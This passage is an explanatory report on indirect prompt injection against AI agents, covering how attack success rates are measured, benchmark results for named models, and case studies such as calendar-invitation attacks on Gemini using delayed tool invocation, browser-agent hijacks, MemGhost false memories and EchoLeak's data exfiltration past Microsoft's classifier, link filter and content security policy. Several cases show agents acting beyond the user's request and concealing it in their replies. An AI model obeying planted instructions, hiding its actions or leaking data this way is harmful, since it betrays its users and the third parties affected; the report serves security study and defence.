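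The results didn't carry over to a real product. Rahman and Kim put some of the same pages online and asked ChatGPT to summarise them, with a fake secret in the conversation. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 trials, though the true rate could be as high as 7.4%. They couldn't tell whether this was because the product used a different model, filtered the page or had stricter instructions. In this test, the secret could leak only through the reply.

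The test setup was also much simpler than a working agent. The agent made one decision per trial, the secret had no legitimate use in the task, and the models were small or old by 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. A more durable finding is that a model can refuse every obvious attack in a test and still comply with the same request in more ordinary language.

### What an attack success rate counts

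The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, but testers decide what counts as a success or an attempt. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, has several published rates. Some come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Others come from a separate Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

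| Rate for Opus 4.5 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | All attempts on the model in the competition |
| 2.5% | Stored attacks from the competition that had already worked on at least one model |
| 4.7% | A single "very strong" attack in the benchmark |
| 35.1% | Competition scenarios in which at least one attempt worked |
| 63% | At least one success in 100 attempts in the benchmark |

In the competition, an attack usually succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for the reply in roughly half of those, giving an overall attack success rate of 8.5%. When Opus 4.5 carried out the action, its reply met the conditions less than a quarter of the time. If the organisers had counted harmful actions alone, Gemini's rate would have been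 about twice as high and Opus 4.5's about four times as high.

Other tests define a successful attack differently. In the human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which was based on AgentDojo, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Automated attacks in the same study had to achieve only the attacker's task. The scoring method can also change the result for the same runs. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several kinds of agent, a language model judge classified 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while the rate was 15.4% under fixed checks.

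How often an injection succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections into documents that models use to produce compliance paperwork. Average success ranged from 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. On Sonnet 5, attempts to steal data worked 2% of the time and attempts to override its instructions never worked, so attacks with some other goal must have succeeded more than one time in ten. A dangerous goal can also make a model look more resistant to injection than it is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) argues for testing with harmless goals, because a model may treat the injected text as a real instruction and refuse only because the requested action is harmful.

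The setting can matter even more. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's own safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in the model's system card. In a restricted coding environment, attacks failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a single-attempt success rate in coding of 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The coding attacks on Opus 4.8 were adaptive, meaning that the attacker adjusts to the model's responses, which may be why the newer model appears to do worse.

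A stronger attacker can succeed far more often. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in a copy of the Gray Swan competition and reports that it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. But GPT-Red's result shows that the bound holds only for attackers about as skilled as those participants.

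### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success and the attacker makes k = 100 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and that chance reaches 50% at around the 69th attempt.

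The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the outcome of one doesn't affect the others, so its predictions can be far off. From Opus 4.5's single-attempt benchmark rate of 4.7%, it predicts about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, because repeated attempts never work in the other half. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. The formula is useful for showing how fast a small risk grows, but a measured rate for many attempts is better evidence when one exists.

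Here k is the number of attacks, not the number of messages an agent reads. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even a low rate matters when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day, but the risk also depends on how many of those inputs are hostile. Finding that out requires evidence from the live web.

### From AgentDojo to public competitions

Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo in 2024. Each test gives the agent a task from its user and plants a competing task in the data that its tools return. The software then checks what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues note that AgentDojo covers agents that call tools, but not coding agents or agents that operate a screen, and that it doesn't require attacks to stay hidden from the user.

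Fixed tests like this one lose their value as models improve. Once an attack is public, developers can train models to resist it, so a high score may show only that the model was trained on the test. Adaptive attackers have since broken defences that once had a 0% attack success rate in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

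Competitions deal with this by paying people to find new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect attacks did better than direct ones. For breaches of confidentiality, their average success rate was 29.8%, compared with 7.8% for direct attacks. When the researchers replayed a selection of strong attacks, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within ten attempts. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives 3.4%, which is lower than every average in the paper's breakdown by attack type, so those averages must be based on a different way of counting.

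Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition limited to indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants hadn't run out of weaknesses to exploit by the end.

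More capable models weren't reliably safer. The researchers compared attack success rates with scores on a test of hard science questions and found only a weak relationship, which could easily be due to chance. Success rates depended more on which company trained the model, and presumably on how it did so.

The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks to see whether they carry over between models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Some attacks failed when replayed on the same model they had originally succeeded against, so a single failed test is weak evidence that an agent is safe from an attack.

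Fake reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies the researchers identified, at 4.3%. This agrees only loosely with Ye and colleagues' account, because the next two strategies were within 0.3 percentage points and most of the models had their reasoning mode turned off. In the replayed attacks, two of the three most successful strategies used fake conversation messages or imitated formatting marks, which fits role confusion better.

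### Current models

According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition several times between the start of 2026 and August, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and the large AI companies. Their joint benchmark gives the clearest comparison between companies. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, says it consists of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a screen. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had almost reached the maximum score.

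Anthropic published results in its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the probability of at least one success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Company | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
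| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. All the models in the table faced the same benchmark, so their rates can be compared, but Anthropic helped to develop the benchmark and published the comparison. After the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. A company could train its next model to resist similar attacks, and a good score would then be weaker evidence that the model resists new ones.

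Anthropic also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, a result The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes would be compatible with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of real scenarios. The result is a large improvement on earlier models, but calling the problem solved overstates it.

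OpenAI's newest figures, from September 2026, come from its own test. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The 3.77% matches the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which also warns that such rates are not the probability of a breach in real use. The attacks came from OpenAI's automated GPT-Red evaluations, and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra, so the test could overstate Astra's robustness against an unfamiliar attacker.

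Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different attacks and scenarios, so their similarity could be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol was run on both tests. Applying the formula for 15 attempts to its 3.77% on OpenAI's test gives about 44%, more than twice the 20.0% measured on Gray Swan's benchmark. Converting between the tests would require running the same attacks on both companies' models.

The Google results from the competition's stored attacks are for older models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Both rates are much higher than those for Opus 5 and Astra, but the gap doesn't show that Gemini is weaker, because these attacks had all succeeded before. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* includes four versions of Gemini, tested with the protections outside the model switched off. That is a sensible way to study the model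 itself, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against a Google product with those protections on.

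## How a calendar invitation can trigger outside actions

In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, of Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, published an attack in which a calendar invitation got Google's Gemini assistant to open the windows of a flat. The user had only asked what was on the calendar. Most of the success rates in the previous section come from test environments, but their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need*, describes attacks on products people were using at the time.

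### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

The researchers attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. They planted text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, and ran everything on their own accounts. They group 14 scenarios into five classes.

| Class | What the attacker gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Influence over Gemini's replies in one conversation | Gemini recommends an investment of the attacker's choice |
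| Long-term memory poisoning | An entry in Gemini's saved information, which returns in later conversations | Gemini keeps recommending that investment |
| Tool misuse | The other tools of the agent that read the planted text | The calendar agent deletes an event |
| Automatic agent invocation | The tools of a different agent | The Google Home agent opens the windows or turns on the boiler |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on the phone | Zoom opens and streams video of the user |

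The researchers claim 14 demonstrations, but the paper describes new ones for only 11. They argue that the method behind the investment spam would work equally well for phishing, and they outline a self-spreading email without running it. For false memories, they rely on earlier work by another researcher. Yair later writes in SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) that the team's own method never got Gemini to save anything to its long-term memory.

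The role of shared documents is also unclear. The paper's summary table lists a Google Doc as the carrier for the first class, but the text describes calendar invitations for the same scenarios. On the study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair write that an invitation delivered every attack, although one attack in the paper, the theft of email subjects, used an email. The paper shows that the attacks were possible but gives no success rates.

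### From the invitation to the tool call

The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in the event's title. If the user's settings allow it, the event goes straight onto the calendar. The stricter setting for known senders may also let it through. The researchers point out that a boss, a spouse or a former friend may count as known. Such a person may also have more reason than a stranger to find out where the victim is.

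The invitation had no effect until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. At the time, Gemini consisted of a main model, which the researchers call the orchestrator, and specialised agents for Gmail, Calendar, Google Home and other services. The orchestrator passed the question to the calendar agent, which fetched the events and returned a list that included the hostile title. The title was worded so that it looked like the end of the calendar data and the start of new instructions. It was now in the context window of the orchestrator, which could call all the other agents.

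In the deletion scenario, the user asked Gemini to read out the week's events. Gemini did so, and after the user's next reply, the calendar agent deleted one of the events at random. The researchers got Gemini to add events in the same way.

Whether this is a zero-click attack depends on the definition. The victim never opens the invitation or clicks a link, but must ask the assistant a question. The researchers note that people check their meetings and email several times a day, so the attacker doesn't have to wait long for one. They acknowledge both views and call the attack "1/2-click".

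### Waiting for the user's next reply

Google had already allowed only the orchestrator to start an agent and given each agent a private context, so text that reached the calendar agent couldn't directly start the Google Home agent. But the orchestrator still received each agent's output, and in this attack the calendar agent's output contained the planted title.

The researchers got past the remaining restrictions with delayed invocation. The planted text instructs the model to wait for an ordinary reply from the user, such as a thank-you, before acting. The instruction is still in the context window when the reply arrives, and the model then calls the tool in a turn that the user started.

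The technique comes from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red, he reports using it to plant false memories in Gemini. He concludes that it can work even when a product has safeguards against direct tampering with memory.

The delay makes the attack harder to trace as well as harder to block. In the conversation log, the tool call comes directly after a message from the user, so an investigator who looks only at that turn could conclude that the user requested it. The cause is in the calendar data from an earlier turn. The user is also unlikely to connect a boiler turning on with having thanked the assistant for reading out appointments.

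This method also requires the conversation to continue. If the user hears the day's events and puts the phone away, the action never happens. Voice assistants make a second reply more likely. SafeBreach points out that Gemini opens the microphone whenever it asks a question.

### From the assistant to other apps

On Android phones, Gemini also had a Utilities agent that could open apps and web addresses. In one scenario, the user asked about upcoming meetings and then thanked Gemini. Gemini opened a Zoom link, and the phone joined the attacker's meeting and streamed video of the user. In another, Gemini opened a web page on the attacker's server, which started a file download. The request also revealed the phone's IP address, which the researchers used to estimate its location. They also used a web request to send out the titles of the user's meetings.

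The researchers call this on-device lateral movement. Lateral movement means using access to one system to get into others. Here, the attacker moved from the assistant to Zoom and the browser without installing anything. Gemini didn't need its own camera access for the attacker to film the user, because it could open Zoom, which already had access. These attacks worked only on Android because they depend on the operating system letting the assistant launch other apps.

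A review of one agent's permissions would therefore miss most of the risk. It would show that the calendar agent could read and change events, but not that a stranger's text could pass from there to the orchestrator, then to the Utilities agent and on to any app that a link can open. The risk depends on what all the agents and apps along that path can do together.

### Google's response

The researchers reported the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a statement that the paper reproduces, Google lists these measures:

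- Gemini asks for explicit approval before risky operations on a user's Google data, on connected devices or across applications.
- It detects and removes suspicious links more reliably.
- A classifier filters out malicious instructions in the content that Gemini reads.

Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests, and that the defences held. The Decoder's *Attackers can hijack Google Gemini with a simple prompt* reported that the defences were active in all Gemini applications. In the same statement about its tests, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", an odd word for attacks that the researchers had filmed on working products, though nobody has reported a victim outside the study.

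The results apply to Gemini as it was in early 2025, running on models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. The researchers say Google's defences were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests. Gemini has changed since then, so sending the same invitation today would not repeat the original test.

### Notifications instead of invitations

Yair later tested the new defences by planting text in phone notifications. Gemini on Android can read these aloud, so anyone who sends the victim a WhatsApp, Slack or text message can get text to the model. The original form of delayed invocation now failed every time, which is some confirmation from outside Google that its fix worked against the published attack.

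Yair then found a way round it by getting Gemini to ask for permission in a way the user wouldn't notice, so that a "yes" to something else counted as consent. This brought back most of the earlier effects, including the open windows and the Zoom stream. It also had two effects that hadn't been achieved in the first study. Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory, which is shared across all devices on the user's account, and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm.

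The attacker could also change what Gemini told the user without triggering a tool call. Gemini read out a fake message and attributed it to a real contact. The attacker didn't need to know the contact's name because Gemini took it from the other notifications. A driver who hears that a manager wants some files uploaded may well upload them. Because the user takes that outside action, no check on the assistant's tool calls would catch it.

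SafeBreach reported the flaws on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier stopped them. SafeBreach published this work in June 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google made the fix on its own servers, SafeBreach lists no CVE identifier, and there is no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack.

### The July 2026 disclosures

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in about ten days that July. The four cases have less in common than Constantin suggested by attributing them all to one flaw. Manifold Security found that a malicious browser extension could forge a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This attack does not require planted text.

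Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of Constantin's article, covers the other three studies. One team showed that fewer than ten malicious examples could teach a model to write insecure code. PromptArmor, another security company, found that connectors, which link an agent to outside services, often gain new functions without the user's control. Both weaknesses come from how people build an agent or what they connect to it, whereas prompt injection works through what the agent reads.

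The remaining case, MemGhost, is indirect prompt injection. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a tool that writes a single email to a person whose agent checks their inbox. The attack succeeds only if the agent writes a false note into its memory files, doesn't mention this in its reply, and acts differently in a later session because of the note. In one test case, the false note was that the user's daily limit for sending money had gone up to $10,000.

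Across 56 test cases, the whole sequence worked in 87.5% of runs on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. In these tests the agent ran in the background, where it often sends the user no message. The sequence generally worked less often when the user could see a reply. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they don't account for spam filters.

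Dash and colleagues had found OpenClaw much harder to poison. Their agent ran on a different model, but the choice of target file probably matters too. MemGhost targets the core files that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, so the attack doesn't depend on the agent searching its memory. MemGhost also uses a model trained to write the emails, and cruder versions mostly failed.

### Browser agents

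An agent inside a web browser can act on every site where the user is logged in. Browsers normally use the same-origin policy to stop a page on one site from reading or acting on another. As SecurityWeek explains, the policy doesn't restrict an agent that works as the user across all open tabs. The effect is similar to the movement between apps on a phone, but between websites.

Zenity's *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. In both, the researchers planted a comment under a post on X, and a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The comment led Atlas to a website the researchers controlled. In one attack, Atlas then opened WhatsApp in the browser and sent a phishing message to all the user's contacts.

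In the other, Atlas put goods in the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked Atlas in software from pressing the final purchase button, and the researchers never got past the block. Instead, Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to complete the order, and Rufus did. Rufus had received no planted text and was carrying out what looked like a customer's request. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that the researchers had Rufus swap the item for an Xbox, but by Zenity's own account the order was for a tablet and Rufus described it wrongly.

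Zenity presented these attacks at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, along with others on browser agents from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity. SC Media reports that a calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet browser to take over a whole PC in about five seconds, a flaw Perplexity has since fixed. It also reports that Google's Gemini in Chrome deleted servers the user rented from Amazon Web Services, and that Anthropic's browser extension sent phishing emails. These are demonstrations without success rates, and some took a lot of preparation, such as the couple of days Zenity spent on the purchase button alone.

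Google was the only one of the five companies to fix everything Zenity reported. The others said that they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew about them or didn't consider them worth fixing. Zenity reported the Atlas attacks to OpenAI on 11 January, and OpenAI acknowledged them on 17 February. Zenity writes that there is no patch, because such a browser is designed to read content and act on it. But an OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?*, said that the company had deployed an update earlier in the year and would retire Atlas on 9 August. The spokesperson also said that the protections extend to the browser functions of the new ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be true, since an update can block a particular attack without removing the underlying weakness. It remains unclear whether the original attacks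 would work on the ChatGPT app.

### Messages that spread themselves

The WhatsApp message that Atlas sent also asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. A recipient who gave that job to a vulnerable agent could then pass the message on to their own contacts. In 2024, Cohen, Ron Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a more automatic version called Morris-II. *Invitation Is All You Need* describes it as a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that moves from one AI application to another.

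Such a message spreads only if each victim produces more than one new victim on average. Suppose Atlas sends it to 200 contacts, 1% of them ask a similar agent to sign them up, and the attack works on half of those agents. That gives 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1 new victim, which is at the threshold. These numbers are invented, but they show that the spread depends heavily on how many people use such agents. A worm that needs no request from the recipient would spread more easily. It would still need the agent to copy the planted text into outgoing mail, which happened in only some of the runs with Chang and colleagues' test email.

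### What can be undone, and who is harmed

Nassi and colleagues rate the disruption from an attack by how hard it is to reverse. A deleted meeting or a light that comes on is minor because the user can easily undo it. The most severe disruption is the loss of a capability, such as control of the account. Reversibility is a good measure of the change the agent makes, but often not of its consequences. If an attack opens a window, the user can close it with one command, but a burglar may already have come in. The researchers therefore score safety and privacy separately, and they rate opening the windows much higher on both than on disruption.

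| Side effect | How far the user can reverse it | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted calendar event | Fully, if someone notices before the meeting | The user and the other people at the meeting |
| Windows, lights or boiler switched | The device fully, a burglary or wasted energy not at all | Everyone who lives there |
| False memory or scheduled task | Fully once found, except for what it has already caused | The user, and people whose messages the task reads |
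| Camera streaming to a stranger | The user can end the call but can't recall the video | The user and anyone else in view |
| Goods ordered to another address | Probably, before dispatch | The user, or whoever refunds the payment |
| Deleted cloud servers | Only from backups | The owner and anyone who relies on the service |
| Phishing messages to contacts | Hardly at all once people have read them | The contacts, and the user whose name is on the messages |

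Users have to notice a change before they can reverse it, and several of these attacks leave little to notice. A deleted event is missing from the calendar, with nothing shown in its place. A false memory is stored in a file that few people open, so it can affect many later conversations before anyone checks.

The contacts who receive a phishing message are in a worse position than the user. They may never have used an AI agent, they had no say in the settings of the user's agent, and the message comes from someone they trust. Nassi and colleagues' scale measures harm only to the assistant's user, so they rate the worm by the data it steals from that user and don't count the people it goes on to infect.

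## How private data leaves through an agent

To steal private data through an agent, an attacker must get the agent to read something the attacker can't, such as the user's mail, and then write it somewhere the attacker can look. Reading is usually part of the agent's job, since people connect assistants to their mail for that purpose. Getting the data out is harder because few assistants have an obvious function for sending private data to outsiders. Researchers therefore spend much of their effort looking for ordinary features that also happen to send text out.

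The attacker doesn't have to know what the agent can read, because the planted text can include an instruction to pick out whatever looks most sensitive. Someone who breaks into a company network, by comparison, may have to copy thousands of files and sort them later. Having the model select the data matters because some methods of sending it out can carry only a short piece of text.

### Four ways out

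| Channel | What sends the data | What the user must do once the agent has answered |
|---|---|---|
| Link in the answer | The user's browser | Click the link |
| Image in the answer | The user's browser or app | Nothing |
| Tool call, such as a web request or an email | The software that runs the agent | Nothing, unless the agent has to ask for approval |
| Write to a shared object, such as a calendar event | The service that stores the object | Nothing, but the attacker needs access to the object |

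Links and images can leak private data because their web addresses can contain it. When a browser opens an address, it sends the part after the domain name to the server, which normally logs it. Suppose a company has a secret project codenamed Heron. If planted text gets the model to write a link to the attacker's server with "heron" at the end of the address, anyone who opens the link sends the attacker the codename. The page doesn't have to exist, because the attacker only needs the log entry.

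Models usually write links in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which the chat window turns into clickable words. The link text can be anything, so a user may see "project summary" and never look at the address behind it. An attack that relies on a link fails if the user doesn't click. An image doesn't need a click, because browsers fetch images as soon as they appear on the page. The request carries the stolen text just as a clicked link would, even if the server sends back an error instead of a picture.

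An agent can leak data through a tool call without showing it on the screen. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a prompt that made Gemini put the user's saved information and location into a web address and then open the address with its browsing tool. Google's existing protections against leaks through links and images covered what Gemini displayed but not the requests its tools made. Gemini didn't ask the user to confirm the request. Tenable, a security company, reported the flaw on 16 April 2025, and Google told it on 18 June that a fix was in place. Tenable shows how the prompt leaks data but doesn't show an email or web page delivering the prompt to a victim.

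An agent with an email tool can leak data even more simply, by putting it in a message. Shared objects are the least conspicuous of the four channels, because the agent can copy private text into a document, ticket or calendar event that the attacker can open, without sending anything to an unfamiliar website.

### EchoLeak: getting an email in front of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, stored files and Teams chats, and their company's internal SharePoint sites. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found that a single email from any outside address could make Copilot send out what it had read. The group called the attack EchoLeak, and Microsoft later gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives the group's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*,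 and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in the case study *EchoLeak*.

Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but an outside attacker can reach the model by emailing an employee, because Copilot searches the employee's mailbox. Reddy and Gujral call the attack zero-click, although the employee still has to ask Copilot something, which they assume happens at least occasionally in normal work.

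The search also had to pick the attacker's email from everything else in the mailbox. Chang and colleagues later solved this problem by computing a prefix for each expected question, but Aim Labs didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether it ranked text by embeddings. So the researchers wrote a very long email, expecting the software to split it into chunks. Each part had a heading on a different workplace topic, such as induction for new staff or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. This technique, which Ravia calls RAG spraying, made Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, though he gives no retrieval rate.

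Aim Labs had also considered a more technical version. The researchers randomly altered some characters in a text and compared it with the original using one of OpenAI's embedding models. The cosine similarity fell to as little as 0.7, lower than the model's score for two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. They expected a language model to understand the altered text anyway, so an attacker could send many variants that mean the same thing but come up in different searches. This was a theory, and the working attack used the topic headings instead.

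Before the email reached the model, it had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect planted instructions. Such a classifier works only if hostile emails look different from ordinary ones. The researchers phrased the instructions as a request to the employee who received the email and never mentioned Copilot, AI or assistants. Business mail is full of requests to find information and pass it on, and the classifier let this one through. Rahman and Kim's reworded pages got past models in much the same way. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, so it is hard to train a classifier for all the subjects, tones and languages an attacker could choose.

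### EchoLeak: getting the data out

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so Aim Labs first tried to get the data out through a link. It instructed the model to take the most sensitive item in its context window and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Microsoft had foreseen this and was already removing links to outside websites from Copilot's answers.

The filter recognised the common form of Markdown link, in which the address comes straight after the clickable words. Markdown also allows the address to go on a separate line, like a footnote. The filter missed links written this way, but the chat window still displayed them as working links. To be safe, the filter had to cover every form of link that the chat window could display. At this point the attack worked, but only if the employee clicked the link.

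The researchers then replaced the link with an image. The filter missed the footnote form here too, so the image stayed in the answer, and the browser would normally have fetched it automatically. Copilot's web page blocked the request with a content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load material from. For images, the list had fewer than 30 distinct entries, nearly all for Microsoft's own services. The browser enforces the policy, so no wording in an email or an answer can switch it off.

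A policy of this kind checks where the browser sends its request but can't control what the receiving server does next, so it keeps data in only if none of the allowed domains will pass the data on. Aim Labs searched the allowed domains for one that would and found SharePoint. The policy allowed any SharePoint site, including one set up by an attacker, and the researchers could get data out through a SharePoint function that fetches material from other websites to embed in a page. This worked only if the employee had signed in to SharePoint and accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, which someone who has never heard of the site is unlikely to do.

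Microsoft Teams was a better relay. One of its addresses accepts another web address as a parameter and fetches whatever is there. In the final version of the attack, Copilot's answer contained an image whose Teams address included the attacker's address, with the stolen text in it. The browser sent the request because Teams was on the list, and a Microsoft server then sent the text to the attacker's server.

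The employee had little chance of noticing. Copilot can cite its sources, which might have led someone to the strange email. But the email included an instruction to its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed the instruction. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

Two of these failures were ordinary web security bugs. Microsoft can update the filter to recognize another form of link and stop a Teams address from fetching outside pages. The classifier's failure is harder to fix because many genuine emails make similar requests. This helps explain Willison's finding that vendors usually respond by blocking the routes through which data can leave.

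### What EchoLeak could reach

EchoLeak could take only what was in Copilot's context window at the time, not the whole mailbox. Ravia lists the window's contents as the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the company's systems, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. These can include very sensitive material. The employee's question largely determined what the attacker got. A question about a merger could have brought the merger papers into the same window as the hostile email, whereas a question about office holidays might have brought in little worth stealing.

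The company would have lost confidentiality, because EchoLeak copied the data without changing it. Ravia also describes the result as a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", but integrity is lost only when someone alters the data.

Ravia proposes the name "LLM Scope Violation" for attacks of this type, in which untrusted text gets a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He considers the term "indirect prompt injection" too broad to help people build defences. He compares it with "buffer overflow", a broad term for an old class of memory bugs. Programmers developed a specific protection against one kind, the stack overflow, after they learned to treat it separately. He thinks the clearest warning sign in the EchoLeak email was that it referred to information outside the email.

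The term identifies the step that turns a misleading email into a theft, but as a warning sign it would also flag a lot of harmless mail. A customer who writes "please check my order history and tell me what I paid last year" is an outsider asking about internal data, and the employee may well want Copilot to help with the answer. The EchoLeak email was dangerous because of where the data would go, as well as because the email referred to it.

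### From January to June 2025

Aim Labs built the working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft the same month. Reddy and Gujral date the first partial repairs to April. Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May. On 11 June, Microsoft published its notice of the flaw and Aim Labs published its research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the same dates for the report, the completed patch and the publication. Ravia's post is now dated 31 May, before the public disclosure.

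Customers didn't have to install anything, and Microsoft said that none had been affected. As far as Ravia knows, no setting available to a company's administrators would have stopped the attack. Reddy and Gujral call Microsoft's repairs "emergency patches", but the work took about four months.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI product to cause concrete damage. He means that the user didn't have to point the assistant at a malicious document, and that the attacker wasn't limited to a narrow kind of data. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two descriptions are compatible, since the links and images were familiar but the route past so many safeguards was new. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated indirect injection against Bing Chat in 2023, so Reddy and Gujral go too far when they say that people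 considered such attacks largely theoretical before EchoLeak, which was itself a demonstration. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, but there is reason to be careful with Aim Security's claims to be first, because the company sells protection against this kind of attack.

### A calendar event that was itself the leak

The calendar attacks by Nassi and colleagues either made a change, such as deleting an event, or sent data out in a web request. Miggo Security found an attack on Gemini in which the change itself leaked the data. The company reported it on 19 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

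Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* describes an attack on Gemini that begins with instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. As in the earlier calendar attacks, these take effect when the user asks about their calendar, for example whether they are free on Saturday. Gemini then summarises all the user's meetings on a chosen day, including private ones, and puts the summary in the description of a new event with a harmless title. Finally, it tells the user that the time is free, which sounds like a normal answer.

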